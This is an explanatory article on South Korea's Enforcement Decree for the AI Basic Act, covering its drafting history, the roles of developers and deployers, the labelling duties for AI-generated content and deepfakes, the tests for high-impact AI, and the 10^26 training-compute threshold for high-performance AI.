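# South Korea's Enforcement Decree for the AI Basic Act

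## What the decree is and how it was drafted

The Enforcement Decree of the AI Basic Act is the presidential decree that sets out the detailed rules for carrying out South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafted it in 2025. The president signed it on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053, and it took effect the next day, together with the Act.

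The Act's formal title, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), names both of its aims. Most of the text concerns the first, development: research funding, training data, data centres, help for small firms. Lawmakers put the promotional share at 80 to 90 percent, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. The duties for companies stand in six articles, 31 to 36 in the English contents list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). They cover:

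- telling users about AI and labelling its output;
- managing the risks of very large models;
- checking whether a system is high-impact AI, meaning AI in listed areas such as hiring or medicine that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights;
- running high-impact systems responsibly;
- assessing their effect on people's rights;
- for some foreign companies, appointing a representative in South Korea.

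According to a commentary from IAPP, the international association of privacy professionals, the Act gives little detail on the scope of these duties or which company in the supply chain must fulfill them. The decree and the documents under it have to provide that detail.

### Act, decree, notice, guideline

South Korean AI rules come in four layers. The National Assembly passes the Act. The president issues the decree, which binds companies but can only fill in what the Act leaves open. The ministry then issues notices, which give technical details, and guidelines, which explain how to comply.

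Screening job applicants, for example, is one of the listed high-impact uses, so Article 34 of the Act requires a company that sells software for it to adopt a risk management plan, a way of explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, and human oversight. The company must also keep documents showing that it has done so. The Act leaves the retention period to presidential decree, and Article 27 of the decree sets it at five years. The same article requires the company to post the main points of its risk management plan at its premises or on its website, with an exception for trade secrets.

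Article 4 of the ministry's technical notice gives more detail on the risk plan. The plan must contain a policy and an organisation to carry it out, and the company must follow it throughout the system's life cycle, review it periodically and keep track of changes. The lowest-level document is the ministry's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators. It breaks the same plan into eight steps, from planning and identifying risks to cooperation with other departments. It also gives practical advice. For instance, a company may give the work to existing staff, though the ministry recommends keeping them independent of the development team.

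The guideline has no legal force of its own, as the ministry states in it. The legal status of the notice is less clear. Its wording is mandatory, but Article 34 of the Act only empowers the minister to publish such details and to recommend that operators follow them. For these duties, then, only the Act and the decree appear to be strictly binding, and much of what a compliance officer would want to know is in the notice and the guideline.

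### Who has duties and who does not

The Act places its duties on AI business operators, a term that covers companies, other organisations, individuals and state bodies whose business relates to the AI industry. An operator is an AI developer if it develops and provides AI, and an AI deployer if it offers a product or service built on a developer's AI. Users, who receive the product or service, have no duties under the Act.

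The Korean law firm Shin & Kim illustrates the three roles in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter for media companies. Naver and OpenAI, which build their own models, are developers. Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of such models, is a deployer. Someone who makes video content with OpenAI's Sora is a user, even if the video is a commercial product. Roles can also overlap. In its overview of the Act, Shin & Kim describes a firm that is both developer and deployer because it builds a generative model and offers loan screening with it.

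Under the ministry's guideline, a company that builds a high-impact system on someone else's general-purpose model is treated as a developer, because it has substantially changed what the model is for. The applicant-screening company in the example above therefore could not avoid a developer's responsibilities by pointing to its model supplier.

The Act also defines an "affected person" as anyone for whom an AI product or service has significant consequences, whether for their life, their physical safety or their fundamental rights. A job applicant rejected by AI hiring software fits this definition despite not using the software.

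The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, objected to these categories early on. Its comments on the first draft said that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that the ministry applied it inconsistently. CCIA (2025) wanted the decree to separate the duties of those who build a system from those of the businesses that put it into a service, and to reserve the word "user" for end users. The decree could not change the Act's definitions, but it does divide duties between developers and deployers of high-impact AI. If a developer has already taken the required measures on risk, explanation and user protection, Article 27(3) treats the deployer as having taken them too, unless the deployer has made a major change to the system's function. This does not apply to human oversight or record-keeping. Article 27(4) lets the deployer ask the developer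 for the material it needs, and the developer must make an effort to cooperate.

That settles less than CCIA asked for. In its guideline, the ministry says that a deployer that simply buys and runs a system still needs a risk management plan, though it may adopt the developer's. But the Act defines a deployer as someone who provides an AI product or service. An employer that runs purchased software on its own job applicants doesn't obviously provide either to anyone, and looks at least as much like a user.

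The Act does not apply to AI used only for national defence or national security, and Article 2 of the draft decree specifies which tasks qualify. A system that also has a civilian use is still covered. The government now intends to fill the gap left by this exclusion. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that on 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, adopted a general rule of amending existing laws before writing new ones. The committee made an exception for defence and security, for which it will first consider a separate law.

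### From the Act to the first draft

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. The bill, which merged 19 earlier ones, won near-unanimous support even though, as Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the vote came during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, a year before it took effect.

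The ministry had already announced on 15 January that it was drafting the decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree*. It planned to publish drafts by the end of June 2025. It missed that date, as Lee recounts, and the first draft, with 34 provisions, appeared on 8 September, when the ministry presented it to the newly launched National AI Strategy Committee.

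A ministry official told the press that day that a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts had worked on the rules and that the ministry had gathered opinions in 74 meetings. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the official promised to "define and implement only the minimum necessary regulations". At the time, the ministry expected to open the formal comment period in October and finish by the end of the year, but it missed both dates.

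On 17 September the ministry added drafts of two notices and five guidelines and invited opinions on the whole package. Companies could then read the decree, notices and guidelines together for the first time, and trade groups sent in detailed comments in October.

### The legislative notice and the ministry's reply

The legislative notice, the formal period for public comment on a draft decree, ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December 2025. In the release that opened it, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT repeated that it had put promotion ahead of regulation and kept to the minimum necessary requirements. Following this approach, it consulted the authorities for food and drugs, finance, nuclear safety, industry and personal data, and added a rule against double regulation. Under this rule, an operator that has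 taken equivalent measures under certain other laws, such as the one on digital medical products, has also met the corresponding duties under the AI Basic Act. The ministry also promised to suspend fines for at least a year, a period whose length it had left open in September.

"Minimum necessary" can mean imposing few duties or describing them briefly, and critics objected much more to the brevity. CCIA wanted responsibilities defined more exactly. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), which the Business Software Alliance submitted on the last day of the notice period, cites the group's October request for more specific rules and detailed guidance so that companies could comply predictably. Lee reports that South Korea's human rights commission also warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably lead to gaps and loopholes. A short decree leaves the ministry free to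 adjust as the technology changes, but it also makes companies and the people whom AI systems affect more dependent on guidelines that the ministry can rewrite.

BSA went further and asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36 of the Act, which contain all the main duties. Others wanted legislation to delay the Act, and at least one lawmaker proposed postponing it until January 2029.

On 24 December, two days after comments closed, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and bring it into force with the Act on 22 January. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and temporarily suspend fines. The comments had centred on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact AI, the same issues trade groups had raised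 in the autumn.

Two days is very little time to weigh 40 days of submissions, but the ministry had been collecting opinions on the package since September, and several of the objectors were repeating themselves. It also had limited power to suspend the Act's duties. A decree ranks below the Act and cannot suspend duties that the Act imposes, so a true suspension would have needed another vote in the National Assembly, with less than a month to go. The ministry could control how it enforced the duties, and it made concessions on enforcement.

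### The final text

The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026. It took effect the next day, except for the entries on digital medical devices in its first annex, which took effect on 24 January. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes only the closing provisions, which repeal the earlier regulations on the National AI Strategy Committee and carry the committee over into the new legal framework. The decree covers much more than this, and Shin & Kim's article-by-article account ties each of the Act's main duties to an article of the decree.

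Those articles carry different numbers from the November draft, which can mislead anyone who works from commentary written in 2025.

| Subject | Act | November 2025 draft | Final decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users and labelling | Art. 31 | Art. 22 | Art. 23 |
| Safety of high-performance AI | Art. 32 | Art. 23 | Art. 24 |
| Identifying high-impact AI | Art. 33 | Arts. 24–25 | from Art. 25 |
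| Duties of high-impact AI operators | Art. 34 | Art. 26 | Art. 27 |
| Impact assessment | Art. 35 | Art. 27 | Art. 28 |
| Domestic representative | Art. 36 | Art. 28 | Art. 29 |

The uniform shift by one suggests that the ministry added or split an article in the earlier part of the text, which covers institutions and support for industry. In the article on high-impact operators, the rule that credits a developer's measures to the deployer moved from the second paragraph to the third, apparently because the five-year retention rule now has its own paragraph.

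One change beyond numbering concerns when a foreign company must appoint a domestic representative. In the ministry's November summary, a company had to do so if it exceeded certain revenue or user thresholds, or if the authorities had asked it for data after an incident involving its AI service. According to Shin & Kim, the final decree replaces the data request with a fine for disobeying a corrective order, which is a ministry order to stop or repair a breach. That is a considerably higher bar, because a company must now have disobeyed an order and been fined before this ground applies. Both documents are summaries and may omit smaller changes in wording, but they suggest that the ministry left the draft mostly unchanged, as it said on 24 December it would.

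The government has amended the January 2026 text once, approving the changes on 14 July 2026 to match a revision of the Act. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the amendments deal with public procurement and support for startups and vulnerable groups.

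## Notice and labelling of AI-generated content

The Act's transparency duties probably reach more companies than any of its other duties, since they apply to every operator that offers generative AI to users in South Korea. Article 31 of the Act sets three such duties, and Article 23 of the decree lists ways to comply. An operator must tell users beforehand that a product or service runs on AI, label generative AI output, and clearly disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality.

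Much of the practical detail is in the ministry's transparency guideline. According to a lawyers' note published by Chambers and Partners, a legal directory, the ministry revised this guideline more than the other four after the autumn consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* dates the revised text to 27 January 2026, five days after the duties took effect.

### The three duties

Operators must give advance notice that a service uses generative AI or high-impact AI, so software that only ranks job applicants needs it too. They can put the notice in a contract, a manual or the terms of service, show it on the screen, or, for an offline service, post it where customers will see it before use. A sentence in the terms of service is enough, though few users will read it.

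The labelling requirement applies only to the output of generative AI. The operator may choose a mark that people can perceive, such as a logo, or one that only software can read, such as a hidden watermark or a line in the file's metadata. An operator that chooses a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI generated the output.

For deepfakes, the guideline accepts only marks that people can perceive. A hidden watermark can help a platform or an investigator, but someone fooled by a realistic video has no reason to check for one. Article 23(3) of the decree also directs operators to consider their main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances. A blind person can't see a logo, a deaf person can't hear a spoken announcement, and a child may not understand a symbol. The article mentions software as one way for users to perceive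 the disclosure, which is looser than the guideline. But an operator relying on a detection tool alone would struggle to show that users can "clearly" recognise the fake, as the Act requires.

All three duties fall on the operator that delivers the product or service to the end user. The Chambers note calls these operators "AI deployers", which is too narrow. OpenAI is a developer, but it also has these duties because it offers ChatGPT directly to the public.

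Two exceptions can lift all or part of the notice and labelling duties. One covers AI that an operator uses only for its own internal business, such as a model that summarises staff meetings. The other covers cases where the use of AI is obvious. According to Shin & Kim (2026), the service's name, text on the screen or the product's exterior, or the output itself can make it obvious. This second exception relaxes the duties less than it seems to, because an operator that displays "AI" on its screen has more or less given notice already. In its November summary, the Ministry of Science and ICT also reserved the power to add exceptions by ministerial notice as technology changes.

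### A chatbot's answer

If a travel company runs a chatbot on a model it licenses from a developer, the company is the deployer and owes the notice and labelling duties. It can give advance notice in its terms of service or on the opening screen. It doesn't have to label every answer, because an initial notice or a logo that stays in the chat window covers the whole conversation.

The guideline sets similarly light requirements for other output that stays inside a service. A voice assistant must identify itself as AI before use but need not repeat this with each reply. A game can disclose an AI character in the character's name or first line of dialogue. A document-drafting tool must show a logo and give prior notice but need not label individual drafts. Shin & Kim adds that a virtual pop artist who chats with fans through AI would count as a conversational service.

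When a user downloads or shares the output, the label must be on the output itself, even if the service has already disclosed the use of AI on screen.

| Exported output | Mark people can perceive | Mark machines can read |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Statement in the document header | Metadata |
| Image | Logo in the image | Watermark or metadata |
| Ordinary video | Logo, or notice at the start | Watermark or metadata |
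| Audio | Notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Deepfake video | Logo or similar sign throughout | Not sufficient |

If the travel chatbot offers its itinerary as a file, the company has to mark the file. The guideline's entries for text cover files and computer code, so an answer that a customer pastes into an email does not seem to need a mark.

### A cartoon with an invisible watermark

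If an image service draws a cartoon cat for someone's blog, the deepfake rule does not apply, because nobody would mistake the cat for a real one. The service may use an invisible watermark, but only if it also displays or speaks a message at download saying that AI generated the image.

However, the message goes to the blogger, who ordered the picture and already knows where it came from. The blog's readers see an unmarked cartoon and would need software to find the watermark. This hardly matters for a cartoon cat, but it matters more for an image that misleads some people yet is not quite realistic enough to count as a deepfake. Deciding which images are deepfakes is a matter of judgement.

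### A realistic video of a politician

According to Lee, AI-generated photos circulated during the 2025 presidential campaign showed the candidate Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. A video service that produced a realistic clip of the same scene would have to keep a logo or similar sign on the screen throughout playback, whereas ordinary AI video needs only a notice at the start. The stricter rule is sensible because anyone can trim the opening seconds from a clip before sharing it.

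The user might say that the clip is satire. For artistic or creative works, Article 31(3) lets the operator disclose AI use in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing, for example at a different time from the main content. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that human-recognisable labels for deepfakes are mandatory "without exception", which is consistent with the artistic rule if that rule changes only how the operator discloses. It is unclear how a video service should know, when it generates the clip, whether it is making satire or propaganda.

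Game companies have complained about the same provision. Kim's *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* reports that they found it unclear how disclosure applies to interactive works that count as artistic expression. Regulators replied that games could use labels that do not disrupt play, but gave no concrete standard. The guideline's examples of AI characters and voices resolve part of this uncertainty.

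South Korea's election law bans election-related deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled, so a label would not make the politician's video lawful. The labelling duty also applies only to the company behind the video tool, not to the campaigner who posts the clip.

### A film studio and its AI tool

A film studio that uses AI to make an actor look thirty years younger is normally a user too. In Shin & Kim's analysis of this case, which draws on the ministry's guidelines, the company that develops the facial technology is a developer, and the one that sells a de-aging service to film-makers is a deployer. Both have transparency duties, but the studio, the streaming platform that shows the film and the audience have none. A studio that sold its own de-aging system to others would be an operator. Shin & Kim treats studios as users because they neither develop nor provide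 AI, so a studio that built a system only for its own films would be harder to classify.

The de-aging service delivers footage that looks real, so the footage needs a disclosure, though the artistic exception allows it to be unobtrusive. The studio then edits the footage and may cut the disclosure out. Shin & Kim notes that the law currently provides no basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a mark.

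The loss is small for a feature film, since audiences expect visual effects, but the same gap protects someone who crops the logo from a fake speech. This seems the most serious weakness in the labelling rules. The decree could not have fixed it, because the Act puts no duties on users.

Other laws may close the gap for advertising. A bill to amend the law on information and communications networks would require those who publish advertisements to label AI content. On 8 April 2026, the Fair Trade Commission also proposed a rule for advertisements in which an AI-generated person recommends a product. The commission was responding to synthetic "doctors" and "professors" who promote health supplements, cosmetics and medical services, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 가상인물 표시의무를 도입한 『추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침』 개정안 행정예고* (2026). The draft rule would require a clear statement that the person is virtual.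 Both proposals cover the advertisement itself, regardless of who made the AI tool used to create it.

### What the trade bodies asked for

CCIA (2025), commenting on the September draft, wanted the transparency duties to fall on deployers alone. It argued that developers, particularly those abroad, often cannot see how customers adapt their models or present them to the public. The guideline partly meets this request by focusing on whoever serves the end user. But in the film example, the developer of the de-aging technology still has a duty, which is hard to reconcile with that focus if the developer supplies only other businesses.

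CCIA had three further requests:

- It asked that one clear mark satisfy several duties at once. The November draft partly granted this by waiving the ordinary label where an operator makes the clear disclosure required for a deepfake.
- It wanted operators that follow equivalent foreign rules to receive credit in South Korea. Shin & Kim's accounts of the final rules mention no such credit.
- It complained that nobody had explained what a clear disclosure would be for realistic audio. The guideline now accepts a short statement at the start of a recording, apparently even for a cloned voice. This is easy to follow but weak, because a listener who hears only an excerpt gets no warning.

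BSA focused on a change between drafts. In September the ministry proposed accepting any label that a human or a machine could read. In November it added the one-time notice for machine-readable marks, and BSA asked it to restore the earlier text. BSA called the notice redundant, said it was unclear what "at least once" meant for a service that generates content continuously, and warned that users would tire of constant notices. The ministry kept the requirement, but the guideline partly addresses the complaint about timing by tying the notice to the moment of download for exported files. The cartoon case supports BSA's point about redundancy. However, dropping the notice would not have helped the blog's readers, who would need a visible mark, which BSA did not request.

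BSA also wanted the deepfake labelling duty to apply only to content made public, and to fall on whoever publishes it. It argued that publishers know the context, while tool providers have to guess and will label too much. This describes the providers' problem fairly, but many publishers are users, whom the Act exempts. Moving the duty to publishers by decree would therefore often have left nobody responsible for labelling.

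South Korean startups share some of these worries. *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (정, 2026), a paper for the Startup Alliance, reports that the industry broadly accepts the purpose of labelling but doubts that labels will stay on content once it is distributed. The paper warns that companies may meet the formal requirements without preventing much harm.

### Whether a label protects anyone

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, wants the National Assembly to remove the mandatory disclosures from Article 31. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF argues that bad actors can easily strip marks and that South Koreans will still see unlabelled content on foreign platforms. It warns that people who get used to labels may then trust whatever lacks one. It adds that labels do nothing about the harms that worry lawmakers, such as disinformation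 and intellectual property theft. ITIF prefers voluntary provenance standards, which attach a secure record of origin to both human-made and AI-made content, along with media literacy and laws against specific harms.

The ministry replied that watermarks are "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes and follow a global trend, according to Asia Business Daily. ITIF's evidence does not refute this modest claim. Labels can inform people about content from companies that comply, even if they do not stop a determined forger. ITIF's preferred alternative has a similar weakness, since a forger can also strip a provenance record or decline to attach one. The point about false trust is harder to answer, because unlabelled fakes may become more convincing as honest companies label their output more reliably.

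Labelling may do little for the people depicted in AI-generated images. In January 2026, xAI's AI model Grok could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit images. Lee points out that the AI Basic Act would have required only a watermark on such pictures. The watermark would let viewers know that the image is fake, but the person in it may suffer much the same humiliation and has no remedy under Article 31. Labelling is also poorly suited to fraud, because the fraudster has every reason to remove a label that might well protect the victim.

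Lee looks to criminal law for the rest. The law on sexual violence sets a prison term of up to five years for making sexually explicit deepfakes with intent to distribute them, and a 2024 law made viewing them a crime. Neither law obviously requires the company that runs the AI tool to prevent it from making these images, and the labelling rules don't either.

### The bills of summer 2026

Two bills in the National Assembly would change the labelling duty itself. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed one on 8 July 2026 to exempt content where AI only assists with simple editing. BSA had asked for a similar exemption in December, citing the EU's AI Act, which exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the material. BSA gave the examples of a photographer who uses AI to blur licence plates and a journalist who uses it to caption a press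 conference.

Kim's bill may go further. Its examples of simple editing are colour correction and generating a background, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Colour correction rarely changes what a picture means, but a new background can place a politician at a rally he never attended, so much would depend on how the final text limits the exemption.

Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced the other bill on 26 July. It would require developers to mark output in a machine-readable form, and companies that build services on their models to mark it in a form users can recognise. This would clarify who is responsible for what, but it would give developers a duty of their own, which CCIA did not want. The bill might also be stricter than the present rule for a service like the cartoon generator, which can now use a hidden watermark and a single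 message.

Neither bill had passed by 7 August 2026. Both were among nine proposals to amend the Act filed since 22 June. Two of the nine were then open for public comment, and seven were before the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee.

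## High-impact AI and high-performance AI

The Act's heavier duties apply to two narrow classes of AI. A system is classed as high-impact based on its use, so even a small model can qualify if it is used to decide who gets a loan. The high-performance class is defined mainly by the amount of computing used in training. A loan-screening service built on a very large model can belong to both classes.

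*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government counted no domestic service as high-impact and believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the test for high-performance AI. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the September draft, had already called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic".

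### Which systems count as high-impact

Article 2 of the Act, in CSET's translation, lists ten areas of use:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- systems for providing and using health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
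- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service
- student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh entry allows the decree to add areas. The final decree appears to have added none, since the ministry's guideline on operators' duties lists only these ten. The National Human Rights Commission had asked for more in its opinion of 21 December 2025. According to *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a joint statement by Korean civil society organisations, the commission wanted the decree to define the areas concretely and to include, at a minimum, systems that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act itself does not prohibit any type of AI.

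A system in a listed area qualifies as high-impact only if it may also significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Under the decree, the operator must consider the area of use, the effect on fundamental rights, the severity and frequency of the risk, and the features of the sector. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) describes how the draft guideline turned this into a two-step test. The operator first checks whether the system is in a listed area, then judges how important the affected rights are and how much the AI increases the risk to them. The operator may also weigh the system's benefits and social acceptability.

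These factors leave a lot to judgement. CCIA listed the process for scoping high-impact AI among its "serious concerns" with the September draft, and BSA asked the ministry to align the risk assessment factors. The ministry responded with a separate guideline that gives criteria and examples for each sector. The guideline helps, but it isn't a very stable basis for compliance, because Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records a revision on 29 January, one week after the final version came out.

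Operators must classify their own systems before offering them. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to reply and can extend this once by another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. The ministry can consult an expert committee, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. An operator that already considers its system high-impact can carry out the duties without asking.

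A company may face no consequences for skipping the self-check itself. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists neglecting the duties for high-impact AI among the breaches that the ministry can investigate, but does not list failing to check. A company that skips the check still risks wrongly assuming that its system is exempt from those duties.

### A loan, a job application and a self-driving car

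Loan screening is in a listed area, so whether a system is high-impact depends on how much it affects the applicant. A model that refuses mortgages can keep people out of a home and repeat the same bias across thousands of applications, while a model that checks whether a form is complete does neither. According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a law review article by a member of the National AI Strategy Committee, the final guideline covers certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects. That wording doesn't require full automation. But according to Jie, the ministry's position is that high-impact AI means fully automated systems, in finance and in other areas. A lender whose staff approve each decision could reasonably conclude either that its system is high-impact or that it isn't.

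According to Park's summary, the guideline covers hiring systems only if they are fully automated. Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter who makes the final decision would then not count as high-impact. Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* reports that some held that AI is high-impact only when no human takes part in the final decision, while others wanted to include every algorithm that might infringe fundamental rights.

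The Act's wording favours a broader reading than the guideline's, because it covers "evaluations" as well as judgments, and a ranking is an evaluation. If the software ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 50 files, a human makes the final choice, but the software alone has eliminated 950 people. The Ministry of Science and ICT seemed to take the broader view in November 2025, when its examples for assessing high-impact AI included recruiters who use a system for reference. The narrower reading spares companies from treating every CV-sorting tool as high-impact, but it also gives them a reason to add a reviewer who merely approves what the software suggests.

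Self-driving cars are the clearest case of high-impact AI. Transport is on the list, a mistake can kill, and a car at Level 4 or above drives without needing human intervention. In January 2026, officials named such cars as the most likely candidates for the class. However, the decree's rule against double regulation covers self-driving cars, along with nuclear power facilities and self-navigating ships. Operators that comply with the laws for those sectors are exempt from some or all of the duties, so operators of self-driving cars may have few duties under the AI Basic Act even though these cars fit the definition best.

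### What operators must do

An operator of high-impact AI must give users advance notice. It also has five duties under Article 34 and must publish information about four of them.

| Duty | What it involves | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A policy and an organisation to find and treat risks | Main points |
| Explanation | The system's results, its main criteria and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible | Main points |
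| User protection | Measures such as testing, monitoring and collecting feedback | The measures |
| Human oversight | People who manage and supervise the system | Supervisors' names and contact details |
| Records | Documents on the measures taken, kept for five years | No separate item |

The ministry's guideline interprets these duties fairly leniently. An operator can explain serious results in detail and minor ones in general terms. Human oversight need not be round the clock, but someone must have the authority to step in when the system malfunctions. Users also need a way to contest a decision, for example by having a human expert review it.

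Under the guideline, larger operators should have an independent internal team or an outside body check their work. BSA had urged the ministry in October 2025 not to require outside certification, and the guideline largely meets that request, since it allows an internal alternative and isn't binding. The human rights commission wanted operators to keep records for ten years and developers to have a firm duty to cooperate with deployers, but the final decree kept the weaker version of both rules.

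A deployer that makes a major change to a system can no longer rely on the developer's measures. Under the guideline, whether a change is major depends on performance, safety, purpose, context of use and reliability, considered together.

This division of work is harder to apply to open models. A company that builds on one can't fully inspect it, so the guideline suggests checking reported weaknesses, testing the model with hostile inputs and adding filters. Under the guideline, developers should also inform and train the businesses that deploy their systems, but, as Park points out, a developer that posts a model in a public repository may not know which businesses use it.

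### The voluntary impact assessment

Article 35 requires operators to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights before they offer it. According to Park, operators that skip the assessment face neither a corrective order nor a fine, though public bodies must give preference to assessed products.

The decree specifies what an assessment must contain:

- the groups of people affected
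- the fundamental rights at stake
- the nature and extent of the effects
- how people will use the system
- the indicators and the method for calculating results
- measures to prevent harm and make good any losses
- a plan for improvements

For an impact assessment of hiring software, the ministry gives job seekers as an example of the people affected, equality as the right at stake and gender discrimination as the possible harm. Under the amended Act, the assessment must also consider groups that have difficulty using AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the ministry's draft of May 2026 added job seekers, farmers, women whose careers were interrupted and employees of small firms outside the capital region to these groups.

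The commission wanted operators to repeat the assessment before any significant change to the system. It also wanted public bodies to have a legal basis for requesting the documents. Park objects more fundamentally to the ministry assigning the assessment to suppliers, who often never meet the people affected and so have to imagine how customers will use the product. An employer using a hiring system, by contrast, knows who its applicants are and what it does with their scores. Another law will partly correct this by requiring public bodies that use AI to carry out their own assessments from 28 February 2027.

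### Users and the people affected

Park gives the example of hiring software that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to recruit job applicants. The EU's AI Act gives duties to the developer and the recruiting company and protects the applicant. Under the ministry's reading of the Korean Act, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and the recruiting company is the "user" they must protect. The applicant is only an "affected person", and none of the Article 34 duties mentions affected persons. Likewise, hospitals are users and their patients are affected persons.

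Korean civil society organizations endorsed the commission's demand that the decree protect applicants, patients and borrowers directly, but the final text does not. Article 3 of the Act gives affected people a right to ask for an explanation of an AI result where this is technically and reasonably feasible. But DLA Piper's list of breaches open to investigation doesn't include violations of that right, so a rejected applicant has little leverage if the company refuses. The ministry's guideline only recommends that operators consider affected people who are not themselves the users.

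The ministry had a practical reason for its reading, since the Act would burden most of the economy if every hospital, bank and employer that uses AI were an operator. Park accepts that the narrower reading reduced this burden but argues that it protects the wrong party. A recruiting company can negotiate safeguards in its contract with the supplier, whereas the applicant has no contract with any of the companies involved. This objection is strong regardless of how many systems count as high-impact.

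Courts could also reject the ministry's reading, since the guidelines don't bind them and the Act's term for a deployer literally describes a business that *uses* AI. The National AI Strategy Committee has told the ministry to prepare an amendment under which the duties would protect the "affected person" instead of the "user". The ministry has set up a task force on amending the Act.

### What 10^26 measures

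Under Article 24 of the decree, a system is high-performance AI only if it meets all three of these conditions: its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), it uses cutting-edge technology, and its risks are likely to have a wide and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Act mentions only the amount of computing. The ministry added the other two in the decree, which gives it more room to decide that a very large model is not covered.

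The figure of 10^26 is the total number of operations over the whole of training. The English version of the ministry's November release wrongly gives it as a number of operations "per second", although the attachment to the same release has it right. No existing computer comes near that speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the total, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about 116 days.

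A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or 10^26 operations, which is the threshold. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.9 × 10^24, roughly one thirty-fifth as many. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion total parameters can therefore be far below the threshold.

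California's law on frontier AI also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is lower, at 10^25. The smaller model in the example would fall below all three thresholds, but one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would meet only the EU's. The decree applies to AI systems of any kind, while California's law covers only general-purpose models.

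An operator whose system exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the minister.

### Which models exceed the line

Only a few American models seem to exceed the threshold, and no Korean model does. Park cites March 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26.

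The ministry's statements are hard to reconcile with these numbers. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model anywhere met the computing threshold, though the government expected some to do so soon. Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 were already on the market. In January 2026 the ministry could have relied on the two other conditions to exclude them, but it would be odd to conclude that leading models do not use cutting-edge technology. The ministry may not accept outside estimates, which are uncertain because companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training. If so, the rule depends heavily on what developers disclose.

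The human rights commission wanted to lower the threshold to 10^25 because a limit of 10^26 covered no models in South Korea. The lower figure would match the EU's and cover more models. The ministry kept 10^26, citing international trends and advances in the technology. Korean developers therefore avoid the duties for now, which fits the ministry's aim of promoting AI better than the commission's concern about gaps in protection.

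### Whether computing power is a good test

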